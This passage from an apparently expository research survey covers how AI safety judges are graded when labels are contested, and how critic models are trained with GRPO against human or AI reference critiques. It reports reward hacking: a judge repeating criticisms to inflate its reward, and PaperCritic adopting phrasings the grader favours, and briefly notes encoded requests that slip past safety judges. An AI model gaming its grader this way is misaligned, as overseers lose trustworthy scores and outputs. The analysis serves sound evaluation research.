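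They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell an unclear policy from a difference in values. Anyone who rewrites the policy to say whether a chatbot may change the subject has to decide how firmly the chatbot should correct people, which is a question of values.

The fitted rules are good evidence of a rater's reasons, but not proof. In a controlled test, GPT-4o labelled the same data twice, once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once with instructions to treat drugs as safe, and the rules recovered the difference. But rules fitted to the labels of five ordinary AI annotators predicted only 71% to 83% of the labels on one dataset.

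### How often labels conflict

That dataset was BeaverTails, a widely used collection of prompts and AI responses with safety labels. The five annotators, two versions of GPT-4o and three small Qwen models, labelled responses about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. The dataset has no detailed guidelines, so some of the disagreements probably reflect an unclear standard. Others must be mistakes, especially by the smaller models, so the share of responses with two defensible verdicts could be well below 10%.

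A written rule for each item should reduce the conflict. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rules from 17 regulatory sources to build test items in 13 language settings. Five language models checked each item against its rule, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Ten people then labeled each of 80 sampled items per language, and on average they agreed with the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time.

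So nearly one in five human judgments disagreed with the label, even though the researchers had already discarded the items that divided the models. The average alone doesn't explain the disagreement. If two of the ten people dissent on every item, the cause could be carelessness or an unclear rule. If all ten dissent on a fifth of the items, the labels on those items are probably wrong. Publishing the ratings for each item would let readers distinguish these cases.

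### Forced choices and response sets

Even complete ratings can mislead if each rater has to choose one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which a rater may consider several ratings reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. Raters are usually told to pick one rating, which they call forced choice. The alternative is to ask for the response set, which is every rating the rater considers reasonable. With two labels, the response set can be "unsafe" alone, "safe" alone, or both.

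Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply. Forty accept only "unsafe", 20 accept only "safe", and 40 accept both. When people in the last group have to choose one label, they pick "unsafe" 10% of the time, perhaps because they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt. A judge that rates the reply 100 times accepts the same labels in the same proportions, but when it accepts both, it picks "unsafe" half the time.

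| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "unsafe" | 40 | 40 |
| Accept only "safe" | 20 | 20 |
| Accept both | 40 | 40 |
| Choose "unsafe" when forced | 40 + 4 = 44 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| **Majority label** | **Safe** | **Unsafe** |
| Accept "unsafe", alone or with "safe" | 80 | 80 |
| Accept "safe", alone or with "unsafe" | 60 | 60 |

A grader who compares majority labels marks the judge wrong, even though people and the judge agree completely about which verdicts are reasonable. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because 10,000 people with the same habits would still split 44% to 56%. Comparing the full distributions would reduce the penalty, since 44% and 60% are not far apart, but it would still treat the judge as disagreeing with people.

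Forced choice can also hide a real difference. For example, a second judge might accept only "unsafe" in 44 of its 100 runs and only "safe" in the other 56. Its forced choices match the human ones exactly, so it gets a perfect score, even though 80% of people accept "unsafe" and the judge does so in only 44% of runs.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the process in three steps:

$$O = F \, E \, \theta$$

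Here $\theta$ lists the share of raters who hold each response set, before any mistakes. The matrix $E$ represents rater error, which moves some raters from the set they really hold to another one. The matrix $F$ represents the forced choice, and $O$ is the distribution of ratings that the researcher finally sees. The example has no rater error, so $E$ changes nothing, and the human ratings are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.2 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 \\ 0.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

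For the first judge, the last column of $F$ is 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.60 and 0.40.

A researcher can't recover $\theta$ from $O$ alone, because many combinations of response sets and choosing habits produce the same ratings. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, so that each item has a single right answer. On other tasks, researchers have to ask raters for their response sets directly.

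Once the grader has response sets, it can compare the share of people who accept each label with the share of the judge's runs that accept it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. The first judge's error is 0, and the second judge's is

$$\frac{(0.80 - 0.44)^2 + (0.60 - 0.56)^2}{2} \approx 0.066$$

so the judge that shares people's views now ranks first.

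Response sets don't remove rater error. If ten of the 40 people who should accept only "unsafe" misread the task and report only "safe", the share who accept "unsafe" falls from 80% to 70%, and the mistake can't be detected from the ratings. But in simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that even a 30% error rate usually did less harm than forced choice when selecting a judge. Errors by human raters affect the scores of all judges, so they often leave the ranking intact. Forced choice affects judges differently because each has its own way of choosing between acceptable labels. Rater error did, however, considerably distort estimates of how much content was toxic.

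Decisions to allow or suppress an item based on a single rating differed from those of the whole simulated population 30% of the time. Using three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than correcting for forced choice did.

### Choosing a judge of toxic comments

An early version of Guerdan and colleagues' work shows how much the choice of judge can depend on these overlaps. It uses Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, and treats each comment as if an AI model had written it. Five language models acted as judges, and the researchers wanted to find the one whose ratings would lead to the same decisions to allow or suppress comments as human ratings would.

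The dataset contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried shares from 0 to 40%. The table gives two judges' consistency with the human decisions, where 1 is perfect.

| Share who would also accept "toxic" | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | **0.61** | **0.66** | **0.68** | 0.55 | 0.42 |
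| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | **0.84** | **1.00** |

The usual method, agreement with the majority label, selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every column. It is the best choice in the first three columns but a poor one in the last two. Mistral Small's results suggest that it flagged nearly every comment. Flagging that many matches human decisions only if many people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".

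The response-set method also led to some poor choices of judge. When the overlap was 0, selecting by mean squared error led to Mistral Small, whose consistency was 0.06. At 30% and 40%, the method led to a judge that was nearly the best. Response sets therefore don't guarantee a good choice, and assuming what they contain is a poor substitute for asking the raters.

The published paper extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets, though a typical loss would be smaller.

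### What each remedy does to a sound dissent

A benchmark builder who suspects that some items are contested has several options. The table shows how each would apply to Judges P and Q from the start of this section, assuming the builder correctly identifies all 20 contested items.

| Remedy | Effect on a sound dissenting verdict | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: one label per item | Counts as an error | 90% | 96% |
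| "Disputed" label, left out of the score | Has no effect | 100% | 95% |
| Contested items removed | Has no effect | 100% | 95% |
| Response sets | Earns credit | 100% | 96% |
| A more precise policy that both judges follow on these items | Is no longer valid | 100% | 96% |

All four remedies put P ahead, but they differ in what they cost and in what they conceal.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "disputed" label in C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark of 37,660 AI responses to risky requests. Three language models first label each response "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed", and a fourth decides if they don't all agree. Three experts then check between 20% and 80% of the responses, depending on how much the models disagreed, and their decision replaces the models'. The final labels include 465 disputed responses, or 1.2%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the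 much higher rate at which annotators conflict on BeaverTails, because the fourth model or the experts had already settled most disagreements in C-SafeQA by giving a definite label.

Disputed responses stay in the published data, so readers can count and study them, but the benchmark excludes them when it measures the accuracy of automated judges. A judge therefore gets no credit for correctly answering "disputed" on one of them. If it answers "disputed" on a response with a definite label, Yang and colleagues calculate its score twice, once treating the answer as "safe" and once as "unsafe". This at least shows how much the judge's score depends on its undecided cases.

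**Removing contested items.** *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents act in 1,249 risky situations, such as a request to shut down a computer that other people may depend on. A panel of language models votes on whether the agent's next action is safe, and the main results exclude outputs without a majority. But two votes to one is a majority, so an output stays in the results with an ordinary label even when the dissenting judge has a sound objection.

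BabelSafe's rule is stricter, since it requires four votes out of five, but contested items can still get through. Suppose an item is so evenly balanced that each model independently has a 50% chance of calling it unsafe. The chance that at least four of the five agree is

$$2 \times \frac{5 + 1}{32} = 37.5\%$$

More than a third of such items would stay in the benchmark, with labels decided by chance. Models with similar training are likely to agree more often than independent ones, so more of these items would stay. Removing items also makes the test easier, because the discarded borderline cases are the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong in practice.

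**Response sets** keep the contested items and give credit for any reasonable verdict on them. A yes-or-no score requires a threshold for how much support makes a verdict reasonable. In the example with 100 raters, a threshold of 50% accepts both verdicts, while 70% accepts only "unsafe". The builder also has to collect new ratings, because most existing datasets recorded only forced choices.

**A more precise policy** removes the second defensible answer. C-SafeQA's policy, for example, classifies a response that translates or reformats harmful text as unsafe because the user still receives the harmful meaning. Without that rule, a rater might see translation as neutral. The policy makes an exception when the response clearly presents the text as part of criticism, risk analysis or moderation.

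AURA-Eval has a separate written description of the risk in each situation. The panel decides only whether the agent's action avoids or properly controls that risk. The agent can do so in several ways, such as warning the user, asking for confirmation or proposing an alternative, so the standard can be precise without prescribing one behaviour. But a judge that objects to some other danger gets no credit, however serious.

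Specifying the rating task precisely also saves money. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three on an unclear one. But they doubt that anyone can fully specify a task that depends on ideas like helpfulness.

Grading a judge against a precise policy is fair only if the judge receives that policy. When Zhao and colleagues tested safety classifiers on BabelSafe, they supplied the relevant rule to models that could use one, including their own BabelGuard-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. Those two flagged 49% and 44% of the unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has its own fixed risk categories, flagged 3%. It may be worse at the task, but some of its "safe" verdicts could be correct under the standard it was built to apply. Since some classifiers can't use a supplied rule, reporting the two kinds separately would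 make the comparison fairer.

### When one answer has to stand

There are good reasons to insist on one answer. A filter must either block a reply or let it through, and people who send the same request can reasonably expect the same treatment. When a law or company policy has to apply uniformly, its writers may need to choose between two sensible readings. Once they write down their choice, a judge that prefers the other reading is wrong by the task's standard. There is also no reason to accept two answers when the right one is known, as in an audit for a behaviour that researchers trained into the model.

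A more serious objection is that accepting several answers can excuse a missed hazard. Take the file function from earlier, which is unsafe because it follows symbolic links out of its directory. Suppose 30 of 100 programmers accept "safe" because they don't know how `abspath` treats links. If the grader accepts any verdict with at least 25% support, a judge that overlooked the vulnerability gets full credit. The response sets of these 30 programmers are identical to those of 30 others who noticed the vulnerability and had a defensible reason to tolerate it, so the grader has to ask for reasons to tell the two groups apart.

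Agreement among AI judges is no more reliable as a guide to whether a judgment is defensible. One kind of request in C-SafeQA hides a harmful answer in the first characters of successive pieces of text. Of the 1,072 responses to these requests with a definite label, 976 are unsafe. All seven automated judges that Yang and colleagues tested were worse than usual at detecting these unsafe responses. A grader who took the judges' shared verdict as evidence that "safe" was reasonable would excuse missing a hazard that anyone can find by reading the first characters in order.

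Of the 465 responses with disputed labels, 365 come from requests that either ask for an encoded answer or are themselves encoded. An encoded response usually has a definite meaning, so many of these disputes may be about what the text says rather than whether it breaks the policy. If so, someone should decode the text and label it again.

Leaving out disputed responses could hide failures. Among responses to requests for an answer in code, 9.7% of those with a definite label are unsafe. If every disputed response were also unsafe, the figure would be 18.7%. Across the whole benchmark, the same assumption raises the unsafe share only from 19% to 20%, so the problem can't be seen in the overall result.

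Accepting several verdicts when grading a judge doesn't require a lenient filter. In the example with 100 raters, most choose "safe" when they must pick one verdict, so a filter that follows the majority lets the reply through. But 80 of the 100 consider "unsafe" a reasonable verdict, so a filter that blocks any reply at least half of raters could reasonably call unsafe would stop it. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding the rules fitted to under-represented groups to those fitted to the majority. Because the rules can only mark content as unsafe, this would catch more of what any group considers harmful, but it would also block more replies that most people find acceptable.

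A sensible compromise is to require reasons for a verdict that differs from the label, especially when the verdict is "safe" and the label is "unsafe". The judge should identify the hazard behind the label and the part of the policy that leaves the question open. For example, it might argue that only administrators can create links in `/safedir` and that the policy doesn't cover attacks by administrators, both of which the grader can check. If the judge never mentions links, it has probably missed the vulnerability, even if many raters would have accepted its verdict.

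## Training critics on different kinds of grade

Three projects from 2026 use a procedure called GRPO to train critics on grades. The critic writes several critiques of the same work, a grader scores each one, and the program subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes critiques that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose a critic writes four one-point critiques of the file function, and the reference lists only the neighbouring directory.

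| The critique reports | Score by matching | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbouring directory | 1 | +0.5 |
| The neighbouring directory, in other words | 1 | +0.5 |
| The symbolic link | 0 | −0.5 |
| The `..` path | 0 | −0.5 |

The true point about symbolic links gets exactly the same push downwards as the false point about `..`.

### What a matching reward teaches

Over thousands of examples, a single omission matters little. What counts is how often the people who write references list a given kind of point. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference contains a point the critic is thinking of adding. If the critique has $n$ points and $m$ matches, and the reference has $r$ points, adding the point raises the expected F1 when

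$$\frac{2(m+q)}{n+r+1} > \frac{2m}{n+r}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > \frac{m}{n+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

A critic with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains by adding any point with more than a one-in-four chance of being in the reference. A point's truth matters only through its effect on $q$, so the critic learns to predict what the reference writer will say. If 30% of reviewers wrongly complain about `..` and 10% notice the symbolic link, the critic scores highest by making the false complaint and leaving out the true one.

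This is still good training for a weak critic, because reviewers usually list more true flaws than false ones. The drawback grows as the critic starts to notice things the reference writers don't.

### Rewarding similarity to human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* applies a reward of this kind to judges that critique two responses to a question and then pick the better one. Developers usually reward only the choice, which a judge can get right half the time by guessing. The researchers report that 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, even from strong models. That figure probably includes some sound critiques, because the researchers called a critique flawed when it didn't resemble the human one.

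Their method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for similarity:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right and } S \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and } S > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the F1 between the main arguments of the judge's critique and those of the human critique, as counted by GPT-5 mini, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, GPT-5 mini counts only that error as a reference point. Suppose the judge finds the same error and adds two other decisive arguments. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so $S$ is exactly 0.5 and the judge gets no bonus, even if both extra arguments are true.

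An experiment gave the researchers a reason to trust human critiques over a judge's opinion. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then tested two ways of predicting the labels.

| Grading model | Judges the critique directly | Compares its main arguments with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

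The human critique helped every model, but it helped the strongest one least, so the case for using it may weaken as judges improve. The sample was small and included the human critiques, which may have influenced the labels. The task also suits a reference unusually well, because one reason is often enough to decide which of two responses is better, whereas a scientific paper may have dozens of flaws.

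Training with the bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks tested, raising its average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) The critiques also seem to have become more useful. When another model revised its answers using them, it solved 143 of 164 programming problems, compared with 135 when the critiques came from a judge trained only on its choices. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on how closely the critiques resemble human ones.

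The judge also learned to exploit the reward. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it wrote too many criticisms. When they rewarded F1, it began repeating identical criticisms after long training, so GPT-5 mini now checks for repetition before it counts anything.

Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples had one. For the rest, a second model predicts the bonus from the question, the responses and the judge's critique. This model learns roughly how likely a critique of that kind is to match what a person would write. One writer's accidental omission may therefore have little effect on its predictions, but if most writers overlook a kind of flaw, it will learn to give no bonus for pointing it out.

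### Turning human critiques into a rubric

*EnGRICH* uses human critiques to train a model that writes a rubric, a list of one to five points that a good critique of the two responses should make. A second model, the verifier, labels each rubric point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on whether the judge's critique covers it properly, leaves it out or contradicts it. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each label, the score is

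$$q_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

When the judge makes the right choice, it receives $1 + 0.5\,q_{\text{rubric}}$. A wrong choice still earns 0.

Criticisms outside the rubric don't appear in this formula. Suppose the rubric for the file function contains only the neighbouring directory. A critique that reports both the directory and the symbolic link scores 1, the same as one that reports only the directory, so a true extra point no longer lowers the score. But a critique that reports the directory and adds the false `..` complaint also scores 1. A critique that reports only the link scores 0, because the verifier has instructions to label a point as missing when the critique gives "a different reason". The score therefore neither penalizes nor rewards valid points outside the rubric, and it penalizes false ones only if they lead to the wrong choice.

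The rubric writer continues to train alongside the judge. On examples with a human critique, it gets a higher reward when its rubric ranks the judge's critiques in the same order as a rubric taken from the human critique does. On the other examples, it gets a higher reward when its rubric gives higher scores to critiques that led to the right choice. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two underlying models.

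| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right choice only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH, with the rubric writer frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH in full | **69.2%** | **70.3%** |

In the third row, a rubric writer that learned only from human critiques gave almost no improvement over rewarding the choice alone. The gain appeared when the rubric writer could also learn which criticisms go with correct choices. So human critiques may be most useful as a starting point that other evidence corrects. The researchers ran the RM-NLHF comparison themselves with fewer examples than its inventors used, and the differences between the first three rows are small enough to be noise.

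*EnGRICH* also reports that removing the rubric reward made the critiques worse, but it measures critique quality by agreement with human critiques, which the reward encourages. Using the trained judge to supply the reward for another model is a better test. A chatbot trained this way followed 87.1% of a set of precisely checkable prompts, compared with 84.1% when RM-NLHF supplied the reward and 84.8% before training.

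### Separate evidence for precision and recall

Ryu and colleagues judge precision and recall by different evidence, and only recall depends on matching the reference. Their critic, PaperCritic, is a 4-billion-parameter model that reviews machine learning papers. They first trained it to imitate valid points from reviews of 889 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. It then wrote six reviews of each paper at a time, and each review received an F1 reward, which combines precision and recall.

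For precision, a small model that imitates GPT-5.4's verdicts processes the paper and classifies each point as sound (its premises are correct) or not. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, assesses whether the point seriously threatens a main claim and also does the matching.

Critic A from earlier makes more valid points than Critic B but matches fewer of the listed flaws. The two rewards give them these scores.

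| Reward | Critic A | Critic A without its six valid, unlisted points | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall both by matching | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Precision by validity, recall by matching | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The combined reward puts A ahead of B. It also removes A's incentive to delete its six unlisted points.

Recall still depends on who wrote the reference. Ryu and colleagues added reviews by GPT-5.2 to catch flaws that human reviewers had missed, and GPT-5.2 supplied 73% of the valid points. The recall half of the reward therefore mostly encourages PaperCritic to find what GPT-5.2 finds.

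### What each part of the reward contributes

Ryu and colleagues retrained the critic with parts of the reward changed or removed, and tested each version on 100 other papers with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The scores are percentages averaged over papers, so F1 is not exactly the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
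| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | **45.1** |
| Precision by matching instead of validity | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
| No matcher, so no reward for recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check of soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check of substantiveness | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

Rewarding the critic for precision by matching nearly doubled its recall but left its precision at the level it had reached after imitation training. The critic learned which criticisms tend to appear in the reference, but it got no better at telling whether they were true of the paper. A better way of matching would probably not have fixed this. Ryu and colleagues rewarded a separate version for sharing words with the reference, and it reached a precision of about 25 and a recall of about 35. Matching by meaning raised recall further but not precision.

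The critic trained without the matcher had the highest precision but found only a tenth of the known flaws. A critic rewarded only for precision can get full marks with one safe criticism, so finding a second flaw wouldn't raise its score. The reference is valuable here despite its gaps, because grading against it rewards the critic for finding more flaws.

Removing the soundness check had the opposite effect. The critic still found half of the known flaws, but only 13% of its points were valid, presumably because it could make serious accusations without checking them. The substantiveness check mattered less. All reference points are substantive, so the matcher already rewards the critic for raising serious concerns.

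### Whether the test favoured the winner

GPT-5.4 counted a point towards precision if it was sound and substantive, the same standard that the full reward uses. The model that checked soundness during training had also learned from GPT-5.4's verdicts. The critic trained with the full reward was therefore evaluated on almost exactly what it had been trained to do, unlike the critic trained on matching. This must account for some of the gap between 45.1 and 25.7.

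The comparison is still informative, because users want validity from a critic, and GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with experts' about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Both critics were trained for recall in the same way, and the one trained with the full reward also scored slightly higher on it, 51.4 to 47.5.

Ryu and colleagues ran several further checks. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader.

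| | F1, GPT-5.4 as grader | F1, Gemini 3.8 Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.1 | 33.1 |

PaperCritic kept its lead, and its precision barely changed (48.2 instead of 47.4), so its score doesn't depend on one grader's peculiarities. But the two graders' results differed sharply for the other models. For the same reviews, Claude Opus 5's recall was 74% with one grader and 54% with the other. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could also be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. Gemini graded only these three models, so the comparison between validity and matching still relies on GPT-5.4's grades alone.

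**Transfer to other tasks.** PaperCritic learned from machine learning papers, but it also improved on other kinds of review.

| Task | Precision before and after training | Recall before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*-family papers | 34.0 → 76.3 | 30.0 → 49.7 |
| Code changes | 7.7 → 8.3 | 8.9 → 17.0 |
| Legal contracts | 13.7 → 14.7 | 15.0 → 37.3 |

The recall figure for *Nature*-family papers is strong evidence, because scientists had checked the human points in that reference. The flaws in the contracts are real too, because they are planted conflicts with the law. Precision hardly changed for code and contracts, but the grader there accepted only points that matched the reference. PaperCritic may therefore make as many false points as the untrained model, or it may make more true points that the references lack. The results also compare PaperCritic only with the untrained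 model, not with the version trained on matching, so they can't show which reward transfers better.

**Expert preferences.** Seven researchers each compared a PaperCritic review with a DeepSeek-V4-Flash review of one paper, without knowing which model wrote which. Five preferred PaperCritic's. If both models were equally good, five or more of the seven would prefer PaperCritic 23% of the time. Each researcher also chose the five best points across both reviews, and 19 of the 35 chosen points came from PaperCritic. Ryu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. It suggests that a small trained model can write reviews that experts like about as much as a much larger model's, but it provides little evidence about the choice of reward.

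### Paying less for unlisted points

Ryu and colleagues also tried a version that writes one point at a time and receives a reward for each.

| The new point is | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsound, or a repeat of an earlier point | −1 |
| Sound but not substantive | −0.25 |
| Valid, but not in the reference | +0.1 |
| Valid, and matches a reference point not yet covered | +1 |

If the reference mentioned only the neighbouring directory, a valid point about symbolic links would therefore earn a tenth as much as one about the directory. The difference could be a bias against points that aren't in the reference, or a sensible precaution because the validity judge may be wrong about them. A matched point has extra support, since another reviewer raised the same concern and GPT-5.4 approved it.

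The size of a fair discount depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a valid point is really worth 1 and an invalid one −1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an unlisted point is invalid even though the judge approved it. The expected value of an approved point is then

$$(1-\varepsilon) \times 1 + \varepsilon \times (-1) = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

A reward of 0.1 is fair if $\varepsilon$ is 0.45, so that almost half of the approved unlisted points are invalid. The critic's own accuracy affects $\varepsilon$ as much as the judge's does. If a share $\pi$ of the critic's unlisted points is valid, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of valid points and rejects a share $t$ of invalid ones, then

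$$\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-t)}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

The first two judges in the next table have roughly the error rates that Jain and colleagues measured on feedback about student programs, and the third is invented.

| Judge | Fair reward if half of the unlisted points are valid | Fair reward if 80% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ($s = 0.96$, $t = 0.25$) | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro ($s = 0.84$, $t = 0.535$) | 0.29 | 0.76 |
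| Stricter ($s = 0.90$, $t = 0.80$) | 0.64 | 0.89 |

A reward of 0.1 is close to fair when the judge is lenient and the critic is wrong half the time, but it is much too low for a critic whose unlisted points are usually valid. The fair reward also depends on how strict the standard is. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts rated 82% of the unmatched AI points correct but only 48% fully positive. The reward should also rise as training makes the critic more accurate, but it is fixed at 0.1.

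The low reward also leaves little room for the judge to reject a true point by mistake. A true but unlisted point earns 0.1 if the judge accepts it and −1 if the judge calls it unsound, so its expected reward is

$$0.1s - (1-s) = 1.1s - 1$$

This is positive only if the judge accepts more than 91% of valid points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 84%, the average is about −0.08. If the critic stops writing instead, it loses 0.5 times the share of reference points it hasn't yet covered. After covering nine of ten, it loses only 0.05, so stopping scores better on average than adding another valid point.

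Once the critic has covered the whole reference, it earns +1 for stopping and −0.25 for any further point, even a valid one. This rule does more than discount points for uncertainty, because it teaches the critic that a paper has no flaws beyond those in the reference.

The review-level F1 reward also discounts unlisted points, but less severely. Suppose a review has eight points, four of them valid, and matches three of six reference points, for an F1 of 0.50. Replacing an invalid point with a valid unlisted one raises F1 to 0.56, while replacing it with a valid one that matches a new reference point raises F1 to 0.65. The unlisted point adds about two fifths as much as the listed one, instead of one tenth.

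The point-by-point version reached a precision of 42.3, a recall of 42.8 and an F1 of 37.1. Its F1 was below the full reward's 45.1 but well above the 25.7 for precision by matching. The harsher discount may explain part of the loss, but this version also wrote its reviews differently, and Ryu and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. Retraining it with 0.5 in place of 0.1 would directly test the effect of the discount.

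### A critic that persuades the judge

Increasing the reward for unlisted points also increases the reward for any false criticisms the judge accepts. Training then makes those criticisms more common, and $\varepsilon$ rises as the critic learns which false points the judge will accept. A human reference limits this when precision depends on matching, because a persuasive false point gets no reward unless a reviewer made the same mistake.

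Changes in PaperCritic's style show why this is a concern. After reinforcement learning, 72% of its points contained "can you", as in a request for evidence, up from none. The share containing "but it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% to 42%. GPT-5.4 rated points as sound more often when they contained these phrases, by 15.5 percentage points for "can you" and 10.8 for "but it is unclear that".

One innocent explanation is that asking whether the authors can show something is often fairer than asserting that they are wrong, and a reviewer who asserts less makes fewer errors. But a question also gives the judge fewer claims to check. Ryu and colleagues told GPT-5.4, in its instructions for labelling the dataset, that polite wording doesn't make up for a false premise, but they left this out of the shorter instructions for the model that checked soundness during training.

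A third habit, complaining about inconsistent notation, is harder to excuse. These complaints rose from 0.3% to 9.5% of points, although GPT-5.4 rated them sound much less often than the others. In one, PaperCritic proposed correcting an equation to an identical one. The small model that checked soundness may have let such complaints through, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with GPT-5.4's.

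PaperCritic's precision held steady when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded its criticisms, which is some evidence that it didn't just learn to exploit GPT-5.4's weaknesses, but both models may mark the same false criticism as correct. The seven experts ranked reviews and picked their favourite points, but they didn't mark each point true or false.

The quality of the judge can also decide which reward is better. Ryu and colleagues repeated the training with an earlier version of the small soundness model, which had not yet learned from GPT-5.4 and whose scores had almost no correlation with GPT-5.4's (−0.06). Precision fell from 47.4 to 20.4, recall from 51.4 to 33.6 and F1 from 45.1 to 19.7. With this judge, rewarding validity worked worse than rewarding matches to the reference, which had reached an F1 of 25.7.
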